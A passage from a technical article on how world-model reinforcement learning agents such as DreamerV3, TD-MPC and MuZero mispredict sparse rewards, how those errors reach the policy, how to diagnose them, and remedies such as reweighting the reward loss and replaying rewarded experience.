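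Averaging on the symlog scale biases the predicted reward enough to change this choice. If the bonus is equally likely on any of five consecutive steps, the predicted total includes all 300 when the average is computed correctly, and the agent leaves. With the biased average, the total includes only about 36 of the bonus, so the agent stays.

The same arithmetic applies in reverse to false rewards. If the reward model predicts a bonus at the end of a 20-step detour where the environment gives none, any prediction above 41 will send the agent there, which lowers its true return by 39. A false reward that repeats can be much smaller and still mislead the agent. Suppose the model adds a false 0.8 at every step while the agent stays in a certain place, and the agent can't collect any of it after leaving. The false rewards are then worth $0.8/0.003 = 267$, more than the real advantage of leaving.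 A policy optimised against the model tends to lead the agent to such places, a problem known as model exploitation.

An agent that keeps acting in the environment can correct a falsely predicted reward by pursuing it. But if it undervalues a real reward, it stays away and records few new examples, so the error can last much longer.

### How the error reaches the policy

How much damage an error does depends on where the algorithm uses predicted rewards and what else it learns from real ones.

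| Algorithm | Where predicted rewards enter | What real rewards train besides the reward model | Result of a missed reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 (January 2023), Dreamer 4 | Targets for critic and actor | Nothing | The event has no value at any distance |
| DreamerV3 (2025) | Targets for critic and actor | The critic, with a weight of 0.3 | The critic recovers part of the value |
| TD-MPC | Scores of candidate plans | The critic, fully | The event keeps its value from afar but loses it inside the plan |
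| MuZero | Tree search, and through it the value and policy targets | The first several steps of each value target | Searching past the event lowers the estimate |

**Critic targets.** In the 2023 version of DreamerV3, the critic learns to estimate the return a policy would get if the predicted rewards were the real ones. If the reward model misses the bonus in the example, the critic learns that leaving is worth 39 less than staying, and the actor is trained on that estimate. More training in imagination brings the critic closer to this wrong value. MBPO has the same weakness because it trains its critic on transitions labelled with predicted rewards.

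The actor then pursues other, ordinary rewards if there are any. If there are none, all imagined returns are close to zero, and the term in its loss that favours varied actions keeps the policy close to random. Hafner and colleagues protect the actor against small false rewards in this situation. They scale large returns down to a range of about 1 but do not scale small ones up, because that would amplify the network's noise when rewards are sparse.

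The failures that Lee and colleagues observed in DreamerV3 fit this account. In RoboDesk, the reward model did not reliably detect that the second job was complete, and the agent kept to the first job. In their Earthmoving task, where a wheel loader has to drop rocks into a truck, the reward model missed the rewards for successful dumping, and the agent often dropped the rocks outside the truck. This pattern suggests that the reward errors caused the failures, but the later jobs may instead be harder, so that the agent rarely completed them and the reward model had few examples to learn from.

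The later version of DreamerV3 also trains the critic on recorded rewards, and a rough calculation shows how much of the bonus this can recover. At the step where the environment gives the bonus, the imagined target contains 0 and the recorded target contains 300. If both kinds of target are equally common, the critic's best-fitting estimate gives the recorded target a weight of 0.3/1.3, or 23%, and so includes 69 of the 300. Less than that reaches earlier states, because Hafner and colleagues fill in the values along the recorded sequence with imagined returns, which also leave out the bonus.

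TD-MPC's critic learns only from real rewards. Suppose TD-MPC plans five steps ahead. At the start of the example, the bonus is 20 steps away, so no candidate plan reaches it. The bonus affects a plan's score only through the critic's estimate at the end of the plan, and that estimate is right even if the reward model predicts no bonus. So the agent leaves, whereas the 2023 version of DreamerV3 would have stayed.

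The problem arises when the event is close enough to fall inside the plan. The score then takes the bonus from the reward model, and the critic's estimate covers only what comes after the bonus. Suppose the agent can trigger the event now, or wait for five steps at 3 a step and trigger it then. If it waits, the event falls just beyond the last predicted reward, so the critic supplies the bonus at nearly full value, 296 after discounting. Waiting lowers the score by only about 10, so the planner acts now only if the predicted bonus is above roughly 286. Otherwise it waits, and because it faces the same comparison at the next step, it could in principle wait forever.

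An exact planner would do this, but TD-MPC samples its plans and keeps some randomness in its actions, which may be enough to get it past the point. The reward model's errors can still do harm even when the critic uses real rewards. In the Hand task, plain TD-MPC could not reliably reach even the first target until Lee and colleagues changed the rewards it trained on.

False rewards do much less harm in TD-MPC than in DreamerV3. DreamerV3's critic learns from predicted rewards, so a false reward of 1 at every step can add up to 333 to its value estimates. In TD-MPC, the same error adds at most 5 to the estimated value of a five-step plan, because the critic that estimates the value after the last step doesn't learn from predicted rewards.

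TD-MPC replans from a new observation at every step, so errors in the latent state don't carry over from one plan to the next. Song and Cai's bound multiplies the latent error by 44,850 for a single plan covering a 300-step episode, but only by 10 for a five-step plan. A new observation can also show that an expected event has not happened, so the agent can drop the plan. Early in training, when the model is least accurate, Hansen and colleagues further limit the effect of its errors by planning only one step ahead, then gradually lengthening the plans.

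If the reward model gives the wrong reward for a correctly encoded state, every new plan contains the same mistake, because new observations do not correct the reward model itself. In the waiting problem, for example, the planner makes the same wrong comparison each time it plans.

MuZero's tree search estimates an action's value by averaging over simulations, each of which combines predicted rewards with an estimate from the value network. Early simulations stop before a rewarded event, and the value network's estimate at that point includes the reward because the network has learned partly from real rewards. Later simulations pass through the event, so they add the predicted reward to a value estimate that no longer includes it. If the model misses the reward, the prediction is zero, so the average for the right action falls as the search looks deeper, and the search visits that action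 less.

The error can then persist after the search, because the policy network is trained to match the search's visit counts. The value targets are less affected, because they count in full any bonus that falls within their first several steps. Like TD-MPC, MuZero searches again from a new observation before every move.

Schrittwieser and colleagues found that longer searches helped much more in Go than in Atari. In Go, MuZero matched a program with a perfect model even when it searched for 10 seconds per move, about a hundred times as long as in training. In Atari, scores rose only slightly with more search and levelled off at around 100 simulations. The researchers suggest the Atari model was less accurate. Missed rewards could contribute to that inaccuracy, since Go, unlike Atari, has no rewards before the end of the game, but the experiment doesn't separate reward errors from errors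 in the dynamics or the values.

### Rewards predicted after the episode has ended

An agent with an accurate reward model can also go wrong if it adds up the predicted rewards incorrectly. Nijjer (*The World Model Remembers, the Actor Forgets*, 2026) trained small DreamerV3 agents on one grid-world task after another and found that they lost earlier skills. For the task that the agents always forgot, the reward model still separated rewarded steps from unrewarded ones about as well as when the agents first learned the task. But when Nijjer froze the world model and retrained the actor in imagination with DreamerV3's usual method, the skill did not come back reliably in any of three runs.

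Another method worked in all three. The agent generated imagined rollouts, scored each one by its predicted rewards plus the critic's value at the end, and trained the actor to copy the best quarter. Nijjer then made this a regular part of training. The agents kept their skills, except that performance stayed unstable on LavaGap, a task where stepping into lava ends the episode.

LavaGap episodes last about 10 steps, but the imagined rollouts lasted 15. The world model predicted that the episode would end within the rollout in 99.7% of cases, and its predictions of those ends were accurate. The score used to rank the rollouts ignored them and kept adding rewards and values for the steps after the end. The world model had never trained on such states, so its predictions for them were noise. As a result, the score ranked successful rollouts above failed ones only about half the time, and 10–38%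 of the rollouts that the actor copied ended in the lava.

Multiplying later rewards by the predicted probability that the episode is still going caused the opposite failure on longer tasks, because reaching the goal also ends the episode. A rollout that reached the goal lost its final reward and the value after it, while one that did not reach it kept the critic's optimistic estimate of future reward. As a result, the score almost always ranked failed rollouts above successful ones.

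Nijjer's solution counts a reward if the rollout reaches that step, whether or not the episode ends there. With $\hat c_k$ as the predicted probability that the episode continues after step $k$, the probability of reaching step $t$ is $p_t = \prod_{k<t}\hat c_k$, and the score is

$$\text{score} = 10\cdot\mathbf{1}[g > 0.3] + g + \gamma^H p_H\,v(s_H), \qquad g = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\gamma^t p_t\,\hat r_t.$$

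The first term adds 10 if the predicted rewards exceed 0.3, so any rollout that collects a reward ranks above one in which a reward is only expected later. In repeat runs, the agents passed LavaGap in 95%, 100% and 67% of later evaluations, up from 27%, 19% and 42%.

DreamerV3's ordinary targets leave out rewards after a predicted ending, because they multiply everything after a step by $\hat c_t$, the predicted probability that the episode continues. TD-MPC's 2022 design assumes that the task never ends and has no continuation predictor. In a task where a mistake can end the episode, a plan's score could therefore include rewards predicted for steps after the mistake.

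The new score relies heavily on an accurate reward model. A single false reward above 0.3 earns a rollout the extra 10 points and puts it ahead of every rollout without a predicted reward. The reward model predicted no false rewards in the failed episodes that Nijjer checked on one task, so the agents avoided this problem there. In an environment with hidden or random rewards, the same rule could train the actor to copy the rollouts that the reward model got wrong.

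## Checking whether reward prediction is the bottleneck

Inaccurate reward prediction is only one possible reason an agent fails at a sparse-reward task. The agent may never have reached the reward, its latent dynamics may be wrong, or its planning horizon may be too short. Finding errors in the predicted rewards doesn't show that they caused the failure, because many errors leave the agent's choices unchanged. A developer can start with quick checks on recorded episodes and progress to replacing the predicted rewards with true ones, which usually requires a simulator.

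### Checks on recorded episodes

The first step is to plot the predicted and true rewards over a few episodes. The world model should not have trained on these episodes, because a reward model can memorise rewarded frames. The episodes should also include every kind of rewarded event. If the agent never completes one kind, a human demonstration or a scripted controller can provide examples.

Plotting predicted against true reward shows the direction of the errors. *Models, Pixels, and Rewards* (Babaeizadeh, Saffar and colleagues, 2020) includes such heat maps for a simulated running task. In one test, world models were trained only on low-reward states and evaluated on high-reward ones. The two designs that had scored best on the task underestimated the high rewards, while a more optimistic design had scored poorly. With a sparse reward, nearly all the points lie at zero, so a plot of predicted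 and true reward over time around each rewarded event is easier to read.

The next step is to count missed and false rewards. Suppose an episode has 500 steps and 10 real rewards, and the reward model predicts a false reward on 2% of the other 490 steps. That makes about 10 false rewards, so even if the model predicts every real reward, only about half of the rewards it predicts are real. If the false rewards are as large as the real ones, they double the predicted return. The share of steps predicted correctly doesn't reveal this problem, because it is 98% both for this model and for one that always predicts zero.

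A reward model may stop a policy from improving either by missing real successes or by predicting false ones. *Reinforcing Action Policies by Prophesying* (2025) reports three training runs in which a reward model judged whether a simulated robot's attempts had succeeded. In one run, the model found only 70–80% of the real successes, and the policy failed to improve, although about 80% of the predicted successes were real. In a longer run, the model found nearly all the real successes. The policy first improved, then collapsed as the share of predicted successes that were real dropped sharply. That share also falls whenever real successes become rarer, so the collapse may have caused part of the drop.

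Lee and colleagues counted a reward in Crafter as predicted only if the model predicted more than half of it at the exact step. This rule is too strict when the timing is uncertain. A more lenient rule accepts a predicted reward up to, say, four steps early or late, pairs it with at most one real reward, and treats a run of consecutive predicted steps as a single reward. But a wider window allows more matches by chance. If false rewards fall at random on 2% of steps, the nine-step window here contains at least one of them 17% of the time. Shifting all the predictions by a random number of steps and counting the matches again shows how many are due to chance.

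It is best to count each kind of event separately, as Lee and colleagues did for 19 of Crafter's achievements, because a common, easy reward can otherwise hide a rare one that the model always misses. Each count also needs enough examples. With 20 examples of an event and a true hit rate of 50%, the standard error is about 11 percentage points.

Even the lenient count misses a reward that the model spreads thinly over several steps. Adding up the predictions over the window solves this. For an event at step $\tau$ with a bonus of $B$, the recovered share is

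$$F = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{t=\tau-k}^{\tau+k}\left(\hat r_t - b_t\right),$$

where $b_t$ is the ordinary reward at step $t$, without the bonus. $F$ can vary a lot between events even for a correct model, so the average over many events is what counts. If it is close to 1, the model gets the total right and only the timing is uncertain, which barely changes the return. If it is well below 1, a wider window may recover the rest. If that doesn't help, the model is leaving out part of the reward, and the first thing to check is whether the code averages on the symlog scale.

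Windows around real events can also make a correct model look wrong. If situations that look the same lead to a reward only half the time, a correct model predicts half the reward in each of them, so $F$ is 0.5. To allow for this, the developer can cut whole episodes into blocks, group blocks with similar predicted total reward, and check whether the average true total in each group matches the prediction.

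### Rollouts predicted without observations

A reward model that predicts well on recorded data may still predict poorly in imagined rollouts, where it has no current observation to use. To test this, the developer starts from a recorded state, feeds the recorded actions to the latent dynamics, and repeats the counts and sums on the predicted rewards. The rollouts should be as long as the ones the agent uses (15 steps for DreamerV3). Since DreamerV3 samples its latent states, the test should average over several rollouts from each starting point.

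Song and Cai's bound separates the reward model's own error from the error that comes from wrong latent states. A developer can measure both by also running the reward model on the encoder's latent state $s_k$ for the same step:

$$\hat r(\hat s_k) - r_k = \big(\hat r(s_k) - r_k\big) + \big(\hat r(\hat s_k) - \hat r(s_k)\big).$$

The first bracketed term is the reward model's own error. The second is the change in its prediction when the state comes from the latent dynamics instead of the encoder.

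A reward test needs to give the world model several real steps before it starts predicting. *Neural Motion Simulator* (Hao, Lu and colleagues, 2025) measured how well world models predict the physical state of simulated robots. It compared DreamerV3's 16-step predictions after one real step with those after five, which gave the model's recurrent memory time to fill. On Reacher, a two-joint arm, using five steps instead of one cut the squared error from 0.745 to 0.097. If a reward test starts with an empty memory, researchers could therefore blame the reward model for an error that rarely occurs in use.

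The choice of error measure matters too. *World Models for Anomaly Detection during Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Inference* (2025) computes the average absolute reward error of a trained DreamerV3 agent over 16 predicted steps to detect unusual situations. Absolute error would be misleading for sparse rewards, because when a reward's timing is uncertain, it favours predicting zero over spreading the reward across the possible steps. The method also lets the policy choose new actions during the rollout, so some of the error may come from actions that the agent never took in the environment.

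| Exact-step count, recorded data | Window sums, recorded data | Window sums, no observations | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Right | Right | The problem lies elsewhere, such as in exploration or the critic |
| Poor | Right | Right | The timing is uncertain, which is mostly harmless |
| Good | Right | Too low | The latent dynamics lose the event |
| Poor | Too low | Too low | The latent state lacks the information, the examples are too few, or the code converts the prediction wrongly |

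Recorded failures can help reveal false rewards. *Rollback* (2026) describes a robot-learning method that trains a policy on the outcomes of imagined rollouts, so a false success would corrupt the training data. In a check on a block-extraction task, the world model replayed 40 failed episodes, and the reward model predicted success in none of them. With only 40 rollouts, however, the true rate of false successes could still be as high as 7% (at 95% confidence). A policy that trains against the model may also reach situations that do not appear in the recordings. To look for those, a developer can take the imagined rollouts with the highest predicted rewards and execute their actions in the environment.

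### Predicted and actual returns

The next check compares the agent's predicted return with its actual return. It is best to check the predicted rewards and the critic's estimate separately, since an error in one can cancel an error in the other.

In *Dream-MPC*, Spieler and Behnke (2026) compared predicted and actual returns for their planner, which improves a few action sequences by gradient ascent on their predicted return. They combined it with Dreamer, an earlier version of DreamerV3, and tested three training seeds for ten episodes each on Acrobot Swingup, in which the agent has to swing up a two-link pendulum. The predicted and actual returns differed only slightly. Spieler and Behnke suggest this is because the rollouts are short and the agent replans at every step, and note that the models may be less accurate in other environments.

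This result is encouraging, but it is weak evidence about sparse rewards, since Acrobot Swingup has a dense reward. The agent also averaged only 147 points out of a possible 1,000, so there was little reward that the model could fail to predict.

Even in a sparse-reward task, the predicted and actual returns can be close when the reward model is wrong. In the earlier example, an agent that expects no bonus stays where it is, and it both predicts and receives 5 a step. The returns match because the agent never reaches the event whose reward the model fails to predict. The comparison therefore also needs action sequences that reach the event, even if the agent's policy would not choose them.

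### Replacing predicted rewards with true ones

The most direct test gives the agent true rewards in place of predicted ones and measures whether it does better. This takes a simulator that can save and restore its state. For a planner such as TD-MPC, the developer can run each candidate plan in a copy of the simulator and score it in three ways:

1. with the reward model on the predicted latent states, as usual;
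2. with the reward model on latent states encoded from the real observations;
3. with the true rewards, and the same encoded state for the critic at the end.

If the second score leads to better choices than the first, the latent dynamics were at fault. Any further improvement from the third comes from correcting the reward model alone.

The following three published experiments made related substitutions, but none replaced only the reward. Babaeizadeh and colleagues gave their planner the true simulator, which corrected the dynamics and the rewards together. This helped on some tasks, such as the running task, where the planner scored 671, compared with 447 with the best learned model. But on Reacher, which had a sparse reward in this experiment, the planner scored 85 with the true simulator and between 480 and 801 with learned models. Babaeizadeh and colleagues point to the planner's short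 horizon. If every plan ends before reaching the reward, true rewards can't help the planner choose between plans, while a learned model may predict some reward too early and happen to guide it.

Min, Li and colleagues (2026) came closest to comparing the first two scores in *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning*. Their planner has no learned reward and scores each plan by how close its final latent state is to the goal's latent state. They ran 300 candidate plans in the simulator from each of 64 starting positions, and scored each plan from both its predicted and its real outcome. With one world model, LeWorldModel, using the real outcomes raised the rank correlation between the score and the true physical error from 0.46 to 0.98 on the Reacher task. On the Cube task, the score stayed uninformative even with real outcomes, so more accurate dynamics would not have helped.

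They also found that correcting a smaller part of the prediction error sometimes improves the ranking of plans more than correcting the largest part. The error shared by all plans from one starting position was larger than the error that differed between plans in 14 of 16 combinations of model and task. In six of those, including two with DreamerV3, correcting only the differences between plans improved the ranking more, although it left a larger total error. In a separate test with LeWorldModel, correcting the shared part helped more on two tasks, so this is not a general rule.

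A substitution can also change more than the developer intends. *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (2026) tests a game-playing agent that predicts the next observation for each possible action and uses a critic to choose among the actions. The agent scored 66.4% with predicted observations and 70.4% with the true consequences, which also included an updated list of available actions that the world model did not predict. With the true observation and the old list, the agent scored 65.3%, so the gain appears to come from the updated list rather than from more accurate observations.

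### When poor prediction and poor performance occur together

Without a clean substitution, much of the evidence comes from agents that predict rewards poorly and also perform poorly. Lee and colleagues plotted true and predicted rewards for DreamerV3 on RoboDesk, Hand, Earthmoving and Crafter, and the predictions missed sparse rewards on all four. The missing rewards matched the agents' failures at the second RoboDesk task and at dumping rocks into the truck. At this point, they concluded only that poor reward prediction "can be a bottleneck".

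That caution is right, because an agent that rarely finishes a job gives its reward model few examples to learn from. Both problems could also come from the cameras, because if they don't show clearly where the rocks will land, the agent will struggle both to aim and to predict the reward.

One can separate these explanations by changing the reward model's target and keeping the rest of the agent the same. Lee and colleagues did this with reward smoothing, and also varied the reward model's size, its loss and how its training data was sampled. Smoothing improved performance on the three robot tasks, which is much stronger evidence of a reward-prediction bottleneck than the plots are. In Crafter, however, two kinds of smoothing lowered the agent's score although the reward model predicted more of the real rewards, possibly because it also predicted more false ones.

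Smoothing also changes the rewards that the policy learns from. Some of the reward now arrives before the event, which could guide the agent towards it even if the reward model was already accurate. Lee and colleagues describe improved reward prediction as the only change, but their experiments do not rule out this effect. A useful control would be to train a model-free agent, which has no reward model, on the same smoothed rewards. If smoothing helped that agent just as much, better prediction would not be the main reason for the improvement.

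In 2020, before DreamerV3 existed, Babaeizadeh and colleagues tested five world-model designs with the same planner on seven control tasks with camera images. When all the models trained on the same data, lower reward error went with a higher score on five of the seven tasks, with a correlation of −0.98 on the running task. But each correlation rests on only five models, and only the running task's exceeds the magnitude of about 0.88 needed for significance at the 5% level.

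The pattern disappeared when the agents collected their own data. Babaeizadeh and colleagues then varied the size of two of the designs, and the correlation between reward error and score ranged from −0.85 to +0.94 across tasks. Image prediction error correlated more consistently with score. The researchers suggest that a model which is too accurate about familiar states may discourage exploration, while some errors make the agent optimistic about new states. So a low reward error on an agent's own data can simply mean that the agent has explored little.

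Lee and colleagues describe this study as limited to dense rewards, although two of its tasks have sparse ones. We can still learn little from it about sparse rewards, because all five designs scored above 900 out of 1,000 on both of those tasks when they trained on the same data, which left little room for more accurate prediction to raise the scores.

### Training a new policy in a frozen world model

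In July 2026, Lu, Xia and colleagues tested world models without the agents that trained them (*Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong*). They trained five agents, froze their world models, and used each agent's usual method to train a new policy from scratch entirely inside the frozen model. They then ran the new policies in the real game, where scores range from −21 to 21.

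| Agent | Original policy | New policy from the frozen world model |
|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | −5.5 | −20.9 |
| DIAMOND | 19.7 | −9.6 |
| TWISTER | 17.7 | −13.3 |
| Simulus | 20.8 | −11.6 |
| STORM | 18.7 | −21.0 |

The gap also appeared in games other than Pong. On Atari 100K, a benchmark of 26 games with 100,000 steps of experience each, the new policies scored lower than the originals in 23 games for DreamerV3, 22 for TWISTER, 22 for Simulus and all 26 for STORM. Lu and colleagues left out DIAMOND because of the compute it required. They trained each agent only once per game, so single results could be flukes, but the overall pattern is hard to explain by chance.

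The test can't separate reward errors from dynamics errors. The new policy loses the same learning signal whether the ball vanishes from an imagined game or the reward model fails to predict the point scored when a player doesn't return it. Lu and colleagues found many dynamics errors in the images that the models generated. Balls and paddles disappeared, balls reversed direction for no reason, and STORM's paddle failed to respond to actions. They did not examine the predicted rewards in the same way.

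An extra loss on the pixels that show the ball improved the results of four of the five models in a version of the test where every policy learned from images. DreamerV3's score rose from −19.2 to −13.4. This also suggests that the problem lies in the dynamics and the latent state, but a latent state that keeps track of the ball gives the reward model better input too. This version of the test could also create reward errors, because it converted predicted rewards to −1, 0 or 1 with a threshold of 0.1. If the reward model correctly spread one point as 0.2 over five steps, the test would count five points.

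Pong would allow a cleaner test, because the ball's position determines when a player scores. A researcher could replace the reward model with a simple rule that computes the reward from the ball's position in the generated images. If policies trained with this rule still failed, the reward model would not be the main cause.

The results seem to conflict with the small gap between predicted and actual returns in *Dream-MPC*, but the two tests use different tasks and examine the world model in different situations. Spieler and Behnke measured returns for a trained policy in situations similar to its training data. In Lu and colleagues' test, a new policy can reach situations where the frozen model is wrong, and no new experience corrects the model.

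Lu and colleagues tested part of this explanation by stopping the world model's updates while the agent kept playing and training. With updates, DreamerV3 ended with a score of 1.0. When they stopped the updates at the end of the normal training period and trained the policy for 50% longer, it ended with −21.0. Simulus did no worse without updates, so fresh data cannot explain the whole gap.

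## Giving the reward more weight in training

If a reward model fails to predict real rewards, the simplest remedies keep the environment's reward as the target and change how the model learns it. A developer can increase the weight of the reward loss, replay rewarded episodes more often, enlarge the reward model or choose another loss. These changes need little code, and they can help when the agent has received the information it needs to predict rewards but hasn't learned to use it.

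### How the image loss drowns out the reward

A world model with a decoder minimises the sum of an image loss, a reward loss and a dynamics loss, usually with weights of about 1. *HarmonyDream* (Ma, Wu and colleagues, 2024) found that in DreamerV2, the predecessor of DreamerV3, the reward loss was about a hundred times smaller than the image loss. The image loss adds up the errors in all 12,288 colour values of a 64 × 64 image, while the reward loss covers a single number.

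The imbalance matters because both losses shape the same latent state. Suppose a robot has to lift a small lever. If the model draws the lever in the wrong place, only a few pixels are wrong, which adds little to the image loss. The reward depends on the lever's position, but the reward loss may be too small to make the encoder and the dynamics model track that position.

Ma and colleagues tried reward weights of 1, 10 and 100 on three tasks from Meta-world, a benchmark of simulated robot-arm tasks. Raising the weight made the agent learn much faster. The best weight depended on the task: it was 100 for pulling a lever up and 10 for pulling a handle up sideways.

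To find out what the weight changed, they trained agents with weights of 1 and 100 on the same 250,000 recorded steps of the lever task. They then gave each world model 15 frames from an episode in which the robot failed to lift the lever, and had it predict the next 35 from the actions alone. The model with a weight of 1 had learned a spurious correlation between the movements of the arm and those of the lever, and it predicted both the lever's position and the rewards wrongly. The model with a weight of 100 correctly predicted that the lever stayed down.

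The weight probably has little direct effect on the reward model. DreamerV2 uses the Adam optimiser, which divides each parameter's gradient by its recent typical size, so multiplying a loss by 100 hardly changes the updates of parameters that only this loss trains. The weight does change the encoder and the dynamics, where the reward gradient competes with the image gradient. This fits another test by Ma and colleagues, in which a separate network estimated the true positions of the objects more accurately from latent states trained with the higher weights.

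Removing the image loss altogether, so that DreamerV2 learned from rewards instead, made its performance worse and more variable between runs. Even the reward predictions were less accurate. On the lever task with a reward weight of 100, the squared error over 15 predicted steps was 0.379 with the image loss and 0.416 without it. The reward is a single number per step, so it gives the model little information about what a scene contains, especially when it is nearly always zero.

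### A weight that adjusts itself

HarmonyDream replaces the search for a good weight with one learned number $\sigma_i > 0$ for each of the three losses. In its basic form, the world model minimises

$$\sum_i \left(\frac{\mathcal{L}_i}{\sigma_i} + \ln \sigma_i\right).$$

The logarithm stops training from shrinking the total by making every $\sigma_i$ huge. For a loss with average value $\mathbb{E}[\mathcal{L}]$, setting the derivative with respect to $\sigma$ to zero gives

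$$-\frac{\mathbb{E}[\mathcal{L}]}{\sigma^2} + \frac{1}{\sigma} = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \sigma = \mathbb{E}[\mathcal{L}].$$

Each loss is thus divided by its own average, so all three are about 1. Because $\sigma$ changes slowly, it is a steadier divisor than the loss of the current batch, which would be simpler to use but varies a lot from batch to batch.

This basic form has a problem with small losses, because a loss near zero gets an enormous weight. On a task with a simulated four-legged walker, the reward weight grew so large that the dynamics loss diverged. Ma and colleagues therefore replaced $\ln\sigma$ with $\ln(1+\sigma)$. With $m$ for the average loss, the same calculation now gives $\sigma^2 = m\,(1+\sigma)$, and so

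$$\sigma = \frac{m}{2} + \sqrt{m + \frac{m^2}{4}}.$$

| Average loss | Weight, basic form | Weight, rectified form | Weighted loss, rectified form |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.0099 | 0.99 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 9.5 | 0.095 |
| 0.0001 | 10,000 | 99.5 | 0.00995 |

Large losses are still close to 1 after weighting, but the weight of a small loss grows only with the inverse of its square root. Much of the imbalance therefore remains when rewards are sparse. If the environment gives a reward of 1 every 500 steps and the model always predicts zero, the average squared error is 0.002, and the rectified form gives it a weight of about 22. The weighted reward loss is then 0.044, less than 5% of the weighted image loss if the unweighted image loss is 100 or more.

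### What the adjusted weight achieved

DreamerV2 failed to learn a useful policy on Push and Assembly, two of the harder Meta-world tasks. With HarmonyDream, it succeeded in over 75% of attempts on Push and over 90% on Assembly. On RLBench, another robot-arm benchmark, HarmonyDream raised the success rate by 28 percentage points for pushing a button and by 50 for reaching a target. Its adjusted weights also beat the best fixed weights on most of the tasks where Ma and colleagues compared them.

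DreamerV3's two-hot loss makes the reward loss larger, but Ma and colleagues found that on RLBench the reward loss was still about a hundred times smaller than the image loss. Adding HarmonyDream to DreamerV3 raised its average score on Atari 100K from 108% of human performance to 136.5%, and its median from 42% to 67.1%. Scores rose in 18 of the 26 games and fell in seven. About half of the gain in the average comes from one game, Gopher, where the score rose from 4,936 to 13,043, so the median is a better guide to a typical game.

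Both agents scored zero in the remaining game, Freeway, where the player earns a point only by getting a chicken across a busy road. An agent that has never earned a point has no reward to learn from, so giving the reward more weight in training doesn't help.

Despite their size, these results are limited evidence about sparse rewards. Meta-world gives dense rewards, and Ma and colleagues also used dense rewards on RLBench and for a Minecraft cow-hunting task. On Crafter, which has sparse rewards, HarmonyDream improved DreamerV3 only marginally. Ma and colleagues attribute this to Crafter's clean images and easily visible objects, which mean the image loss interferes less with reward learning.

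### Replaying rewarded experience more often

A higher reward weight applies to every step, rewarded or not, so rewarded examples remain just as scarce. Lee and colleagues tested whether this scarcity explains the mispredicted rewards on RoboDesk by changing how DreamerV3 samples its training data. They drew a sequence containing a sparse reward with probability 0.5 and otherwise sampled uniformly from all sequences. The agent did better than the baseline but learned more slowly than with reward smoothing. They ran each method only three times.

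The method requires the developer to say which rewards count as sparse. It also doesn't balance the different kinds of reward. If 95 of every 100 rewarded sequences show the first RoboDesk task, most of the extra training goes to a reward the model may already predict well. A developer could sample each kind of event separately, but would have to tell the kinds apart.

Oversampling can also create false rewards, because it inflates how often a situation appears to lead to a reward. Suppose 2% of recorded sequences contain a reward. Under Lee and colleagues' rule, 51% of the training sequences do, and each rewarded sequence is 51 times as likely to be drawn as each unrewarded one. If a situation leads to a reward 10% of the time, its odds of reward in the training data become 51 × 0.1 to 0.9, and the model learns a probability of 85%. This bias doesn't arise when only the timing of the reward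 within a sequence is uncertain, because the unrewarded steps around the reward are drawn along with it.

A developer could in principle divide the predicted odds by 51 after training, but the factor changes as the agent succeeds more often. Oversampling is therefore safer when the latent state shows whether the event has happened than when the outcome still depends on chance.

#### Weighting whole episodes

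One can also change how much each replayed episode counts in training, rather than which episodes the agent replays. Nguyen and Lee (2025), in *Language-conditioned world model improves policy generalization by reading environmental descriptions*, did this in a variant of DreamerV3 for MESSENGER, a grid game in which the player fetches a message and delivers it while avoiding an enemy. A written manual describes which figure plays which role. Wins are rare early in training, while losses become rare later. A fixed preference for rewarded episodes would therefore help early on but worsen the later shortage of losses.

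Their weights adapt to both. They group episodes by total reward, which takes one of three values in this game (1.5, −0.5 and −1), and multiply the prediction loss of an episode in group $c$ by

$$\sqrt{\frac{N}{n_c}},$$

where $N$ is the number of stored episodes and $n_c$ the number in that group. If 20 of 1,000 episodes are wins, each win gets a weight of 7.1. If all the others belong to one group, they get 1.01 each, and the wins' share of the total weight rises from 2% to 12.5%. Without the square root it would be 50%, so the method corrects the imbalance only partly. That also limits how far it distorts the predicted odds.

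The grouping works because the game has few possible outcomes. In a task where every episode has a slightly different return, each episode would form its own group and all the weights would be equal. The agent won all its test games in the easiest stage of MESSENGER and about 35% in the hardest, but it is unclear how much the weights contributed. Nguyen and Lee also changed the encoder, removed the decoder and used prioritised replay, and they did not test the weights separately.

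Sampling rare examples more often may correct an imbalance better than giving them more weight in the loss. Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, trained a reproduction of Dreamer 4 on 200 control tasks that had very different amounts of data. They got better results by drawing all tasks equally often than by reweighting the loss. One likely reason is that a rare example with a large weight produces no gradient in most batches and a very large one in a few, while resampling spreads its influence evenly across batches. *WoVR* (2026) also balances its training examples across reward levels.

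#### Prioritised replay

Prioritised replay ranks stored experience by a score, so the developer does not have to define which events are rare. Bierling, Pasero and colleagues (2025), in *DreamerV3-XP*, give each trajectory the priority

$$a\,R + b\,\delta R + c\,\epsilon.$$

Here $R$ is the trajectory's return, $\delta$ is the critic's error on it, $\epsilon$ is the image reconstruction error, and $a$, $b$ and $c$ are weights. Training uses high-return trajectories more, especially when the critic's error on them is large.

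The method lowered the dynamics loss on all five tasks tested. On the Atari game Krull, it also lowered the reward loss, and the agent's score rose faster early in training. These results are weak evidence of better reward prediction, because each task had at most two runs and the reported dynamics losses are training losses. Since the two agents replay different data, a lower training loss could mean better prediction or just repeated training on the same trajectories.

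The score also has no term for reward error. If the frames before and after a contact look alike, the model can reconstruct them well and still mispredict the reward. The return term will usually raise the priority of such a trajectory, but it would do the same for a trajectory whose rewards the model already predicts perfectly.

Curious Replay, another form of prioritised replay, has stronger evidence from Crafter. It favours recent experience and experience that the world model predicts badly. Hauri and Zenke cite a published Crafter score of 19.4% for DreamerV3 with this method, against 14.5% without it. The Crafter score gives extra credit for rare achievements, so the gain suggests that the method helped with events the agent seldom records. The score doesn't show how much of the gain came from better reward prediction and how much from better dynamics prediction.

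### Larger reward models and other losses

A reward model could also fail because it is too small to represent when rewards occur. Lee and colleagues enlarged it from 4 layers of 768 units to 5 layers of 1,024 and then 6 layers of 1,280, leaving the rest of the world model unchanged. Performance on RoboDesk barely changed, even though the largest version has over four times as many weights between its hidden layers.

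They also compared DreamerV3's two-hot loss with squared and absolute error, both applied to symlog-compressed rewards. Reward prediction remained a problem with all three. Absolute error made the agent clearly worse, which is to be expected, since predicting zero minimizes this loss when a reward is unlikely. Smoothing the rewards improved the results with every loss.

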